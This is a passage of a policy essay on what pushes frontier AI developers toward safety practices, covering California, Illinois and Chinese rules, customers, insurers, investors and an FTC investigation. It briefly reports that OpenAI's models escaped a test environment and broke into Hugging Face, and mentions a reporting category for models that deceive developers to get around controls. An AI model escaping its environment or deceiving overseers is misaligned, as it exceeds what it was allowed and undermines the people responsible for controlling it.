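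In the same week that xAI published its December framework, it sued California over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Since xAI was evidently willing to fight a disclosure rule that it thought would hurt its business, its compliance with SB 53 suggests that publishing a framework was a small burden. The lawsuit could still affect safety rules. xAI also objects to forced disclosure on free-speech grounds, as *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains, and a developer could try the same argument against a duty to publish safety assessments.

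Writing a framework has also become easier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, published in November 2025, offers sample language based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53. A company can fill in the blanks in a few weeks, so a framework that appears just before a deadline doesn't show that the company could run an uplift trial or build secure servers that quickly.

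OpenAI made some of its most expensive changes after an accident in July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On August 4, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, faulted OpenAI for not checking that the environment was isolated.

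OpenAI then strengthened its security for training and testing, and paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until better controls were ready. It said this had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Later in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. This is close to Posen's account of military reform, in which outsiders step in once they are alarmed. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to prevent another escape, so the attorneys general were not the only reason for these changes.

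The break-in also exposed a gap in SB 53. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI's models apparently hurt nobody, so OpenAI would have to report the break-in only if it fit a vaguer category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe.

### China's rules

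Chinese developers already test their models for what the government cares about most. National rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to remove unlawful content, adjust the model if necessary and report the matter to the authorities. Under TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, developers build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on subjects from subversion of the state to discrimination. DeepSeek helped draft a later national standard that covers training data, model behavior and safety assessments. The Future of Life Institute notes that this standard doesn't mention the most extreme risks of advanced AI.

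A company that can test its model on thousands of questions about banned content can also run a public virology question set, which is a smaller task. The missing dangerous-capability results at Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai therefore probably reflect what the rules require rather than a lack of capacity. The comparison doesn't apply to uplift trials, which require different skills.

Local rules don't cover the three companies. Shanghai requires compliance reviews for high-risk AI products, and Shenzhen requires assessments in advance, but Z.ai is in Beijing and the other two are in Zhejiang province.

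Seventeen Chinese companies, including these three, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and the commitments' sponsors updated the text in 2025. Signatories promise to put a named leader in charge of AI safety, create teams to assess risks, and take suitable precautions with open-source releases. These promises concern who does the work more than what test results are required. Z.ai has reported having a small safety team, so it has met part of the commitments, but none of the three has published a framework based on them. The Institute's reviewers called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity".

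State control may also explain some of the silence. The Institute cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. If that instruction still applies, DeepSeek's failure to answer surveys is weak evidence about its testing, and foreign criticism would put little pressure on the company. A Chinese rule requiring developers to report tests of whether their models could help make biological weapons would probably change more in a few months than several more failing grades, though the results might go only to the government.

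### Customers

Corporate buyers can get a laggard to accept outside checks when the buyers' own data is at risk. In its June 2026 framework, xAI reported that it bases its security on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information. It said it supports this with SOC 2 evaluations, which are accountants' reports that large companies routinely request from software suppliers. xAI had accepted outside auditors for its security, but the Future of Life Institute could find no outside testing of Grok 4.1 for dangerous abilities.

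The likely reason is that a bank using Grok would suffer directly if someone stole the bank's files, but would gain little from knowing that Grok can't help a stranger make a virus. Buyers could still ask for tests of that second risk, and a few large buyers acting together might get them, but they would be paying mainly to protect other people.

Governments have more reason to care about the public, and they also buy AI. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to CSIS. It already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The executive order of June 2026 kept this kind of testing voluntary. The agreement may be a step toward outside testing for xAI, but it is only a promise until xAI hands over a model and the results can affect a release.

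The Pentagon used its buying power against a safety restriction in its dispute with Anthropic, which lost a contract because it refused to drop its limits on military use. In the adoption rule used earlier, this made P, the reward for adopting a restriction, negative. Other developers could see that Anthropic lost the contract for refusing. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually dropped earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. That shift began before the dispute, so fear of the same treatment can't be its main cause, but it shows how attractive military contracts are.

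The Pentagon didn't object to Anthropic's evaluations or red-teaming, so the dispute shows only that a powerful buyer can punish a developer for keeping a rule that restricts the buyer. A defense ministry could also refuse to buy any model without published tests. That condition would affect xAI and Mistral, two of the lowest-ranked developers, because both seek military customers.

### Insurers and investors

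Insurers helped spread safety practices in the nuclear industry, but they have been more hesitant about AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some corporate policies. An insurer that excludes AI risks has no reason to inspect developers' safety practices, so pressure would come only from insurers that cover AI and charge careful developers less. Those insurers would need data on how often AI causes harm, and catastrophes are too rare to provide much.

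Investors also have too little at stake in the worst cases. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion in damage, which is an expected $2 billion a year. If the developer is worth $200 billion, its shareholders can lose at most that much, so their expected loss is $200 million a year. They would have no financial reason to spend more than a tenth of what prevention is worth to everyone.

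Companies can't treat smaller, more frequent harms as a remote possibility. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and the number of such cases is growing. Lawsuits like these probably encourage developers to improve how models respond to people in distress, but they give developers little reason to test whether models could help someone make biological weapons.

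A stock listing can make a company's statements about safety more reliable. American securities law makes a company liable to investors for false statements in the documents it files before selling shares. Anthropic stated in an amended filing of this kind on November 10, 2026, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR had published its review five days earlier, so the listing may not have prompted the disclosure. But executives who might face an investor lawsuit have a motive to admit such things promptly.

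The same law protects investors only from being misled. A company can warn that its products might cause a disaster and then sell its shares without changing anything it does. Once it has listed, shareholders who want quick growth may also resist delays.

### Does the FTC investigation punish promises?

In the summer of 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. It subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

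The FTC can act against deceptive practices and unfair ones. A deception case needs a misleading claim or omission, so a company that has made many detailed safety promises has given the agency more statements to challenge. A lawyer might sensibly advise a developer to publish less, or to replace "we will not release" with "we aim to consider". But a company that promises nothing can still face an unfairness case, which depends on whether it caused serious harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid.

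Privacy law offers a useful precedent. The FTC has acted against companies that broke their own privacy policies since the late 1990s, and since 2004 California has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post such a policy and follow it. Websites couldn't stop publishing policies, but many wrote them so broadly that they permit almost anything. SB 53 and the FTC could together have a similar effect on safety frameworks, so that every large developer publishes one but few frameworks contain a rule that a company could clearly break.

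The investigation hasn't obviously had a chilling effect on safety commitments yet. After it became public, OpenAI announced its embedded assessors and Anthropic announced its training delay. Before the investigation started, the four leading developers had already weakened their pledges to pause, so it can't have caused those changes. If a company removed specific commitments and gave legal risk as the reason, that would be evidence of a chilling effect. Regulators could reduce the danger by treating honest mistakes more leniently than false claims. Illinois's ban on misleading statements already exempts those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

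### Small developers, outdated tests and companies that leave

The most common objection is that fixed costs hurt small companies. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established developers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, similarly accuses large companies of exaggerating extreme risks to get rules that shut out smaller rivals. The objection is partly right. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 million, but only 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion.

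The state laws largely address this by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from the most demanding duties. At that size, the same $5 million is 1% of revenue. Mensch himself has called European regulation "workable". But a small company can still build a dangerous model, as California's governor pointed out when he vetoed SB 1047. A later proposal would have let the state's attorney general recommend rules for smaller developers, but legislators dropped it, according to CSIS. The EU can designate a smaller model as risky without passing a new law, which seems better.

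Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first to carry out Illinois's audits, since accountants may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits. Here a lack of tacit knowledge could slow adoption, but among auditors rather than developers. Legislators allowed until 2028 for more firms to gain this knowledge.

Critics also worry that laws will lock in bad tests. The state laws mostly avoid this by letting developers choose their tests and requiring them to review their frameworks every year. But this also lets a company choose tests that its models pass easily. The computing thresholds are more likely to become outdated. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. It would be just as dangerous, but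 it would fall far below the American threshold and barely above the European one.

Finally, companies could leave a jurisdiction to avoid its laws. A developer would gain little by moving its headquarters to Texas, because Illinois's law applies to anyone who deploys or operates a covered model in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a national standard in practice, since developers will want to sell in all three. Withholding a product from Europe is more realistic. Meta kept some of its multimodal Llama models from European users in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. But a developer that does this for long gives up hundreds of millions of potential customers.

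Open-weight models are harder to regulate. A developer with no office or paying customers in Illinois or Europe can publish its weights on a foreign website, and people in Illinois and Europe will download them. Regulators could pressure the companies that host the files, but they can't recall copies that people already have.

Large developers can also try to change the law. Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped found, has raised more than $125 million to oppose what it considers burdensome regulation, including mandatory safety tests before release. OpenAI says it doesn't fund such groups directly, and it endorsed the Illinois law. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. The Trump administration wants a national law that would override state rules, and two members of Congress, one from each party, had a draft ready in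 June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A national law with outside audits and lower thresholds could reach more laggards than the state laws do. If it only required a published framework, it would cancel Illinois's audits before the first one took place.
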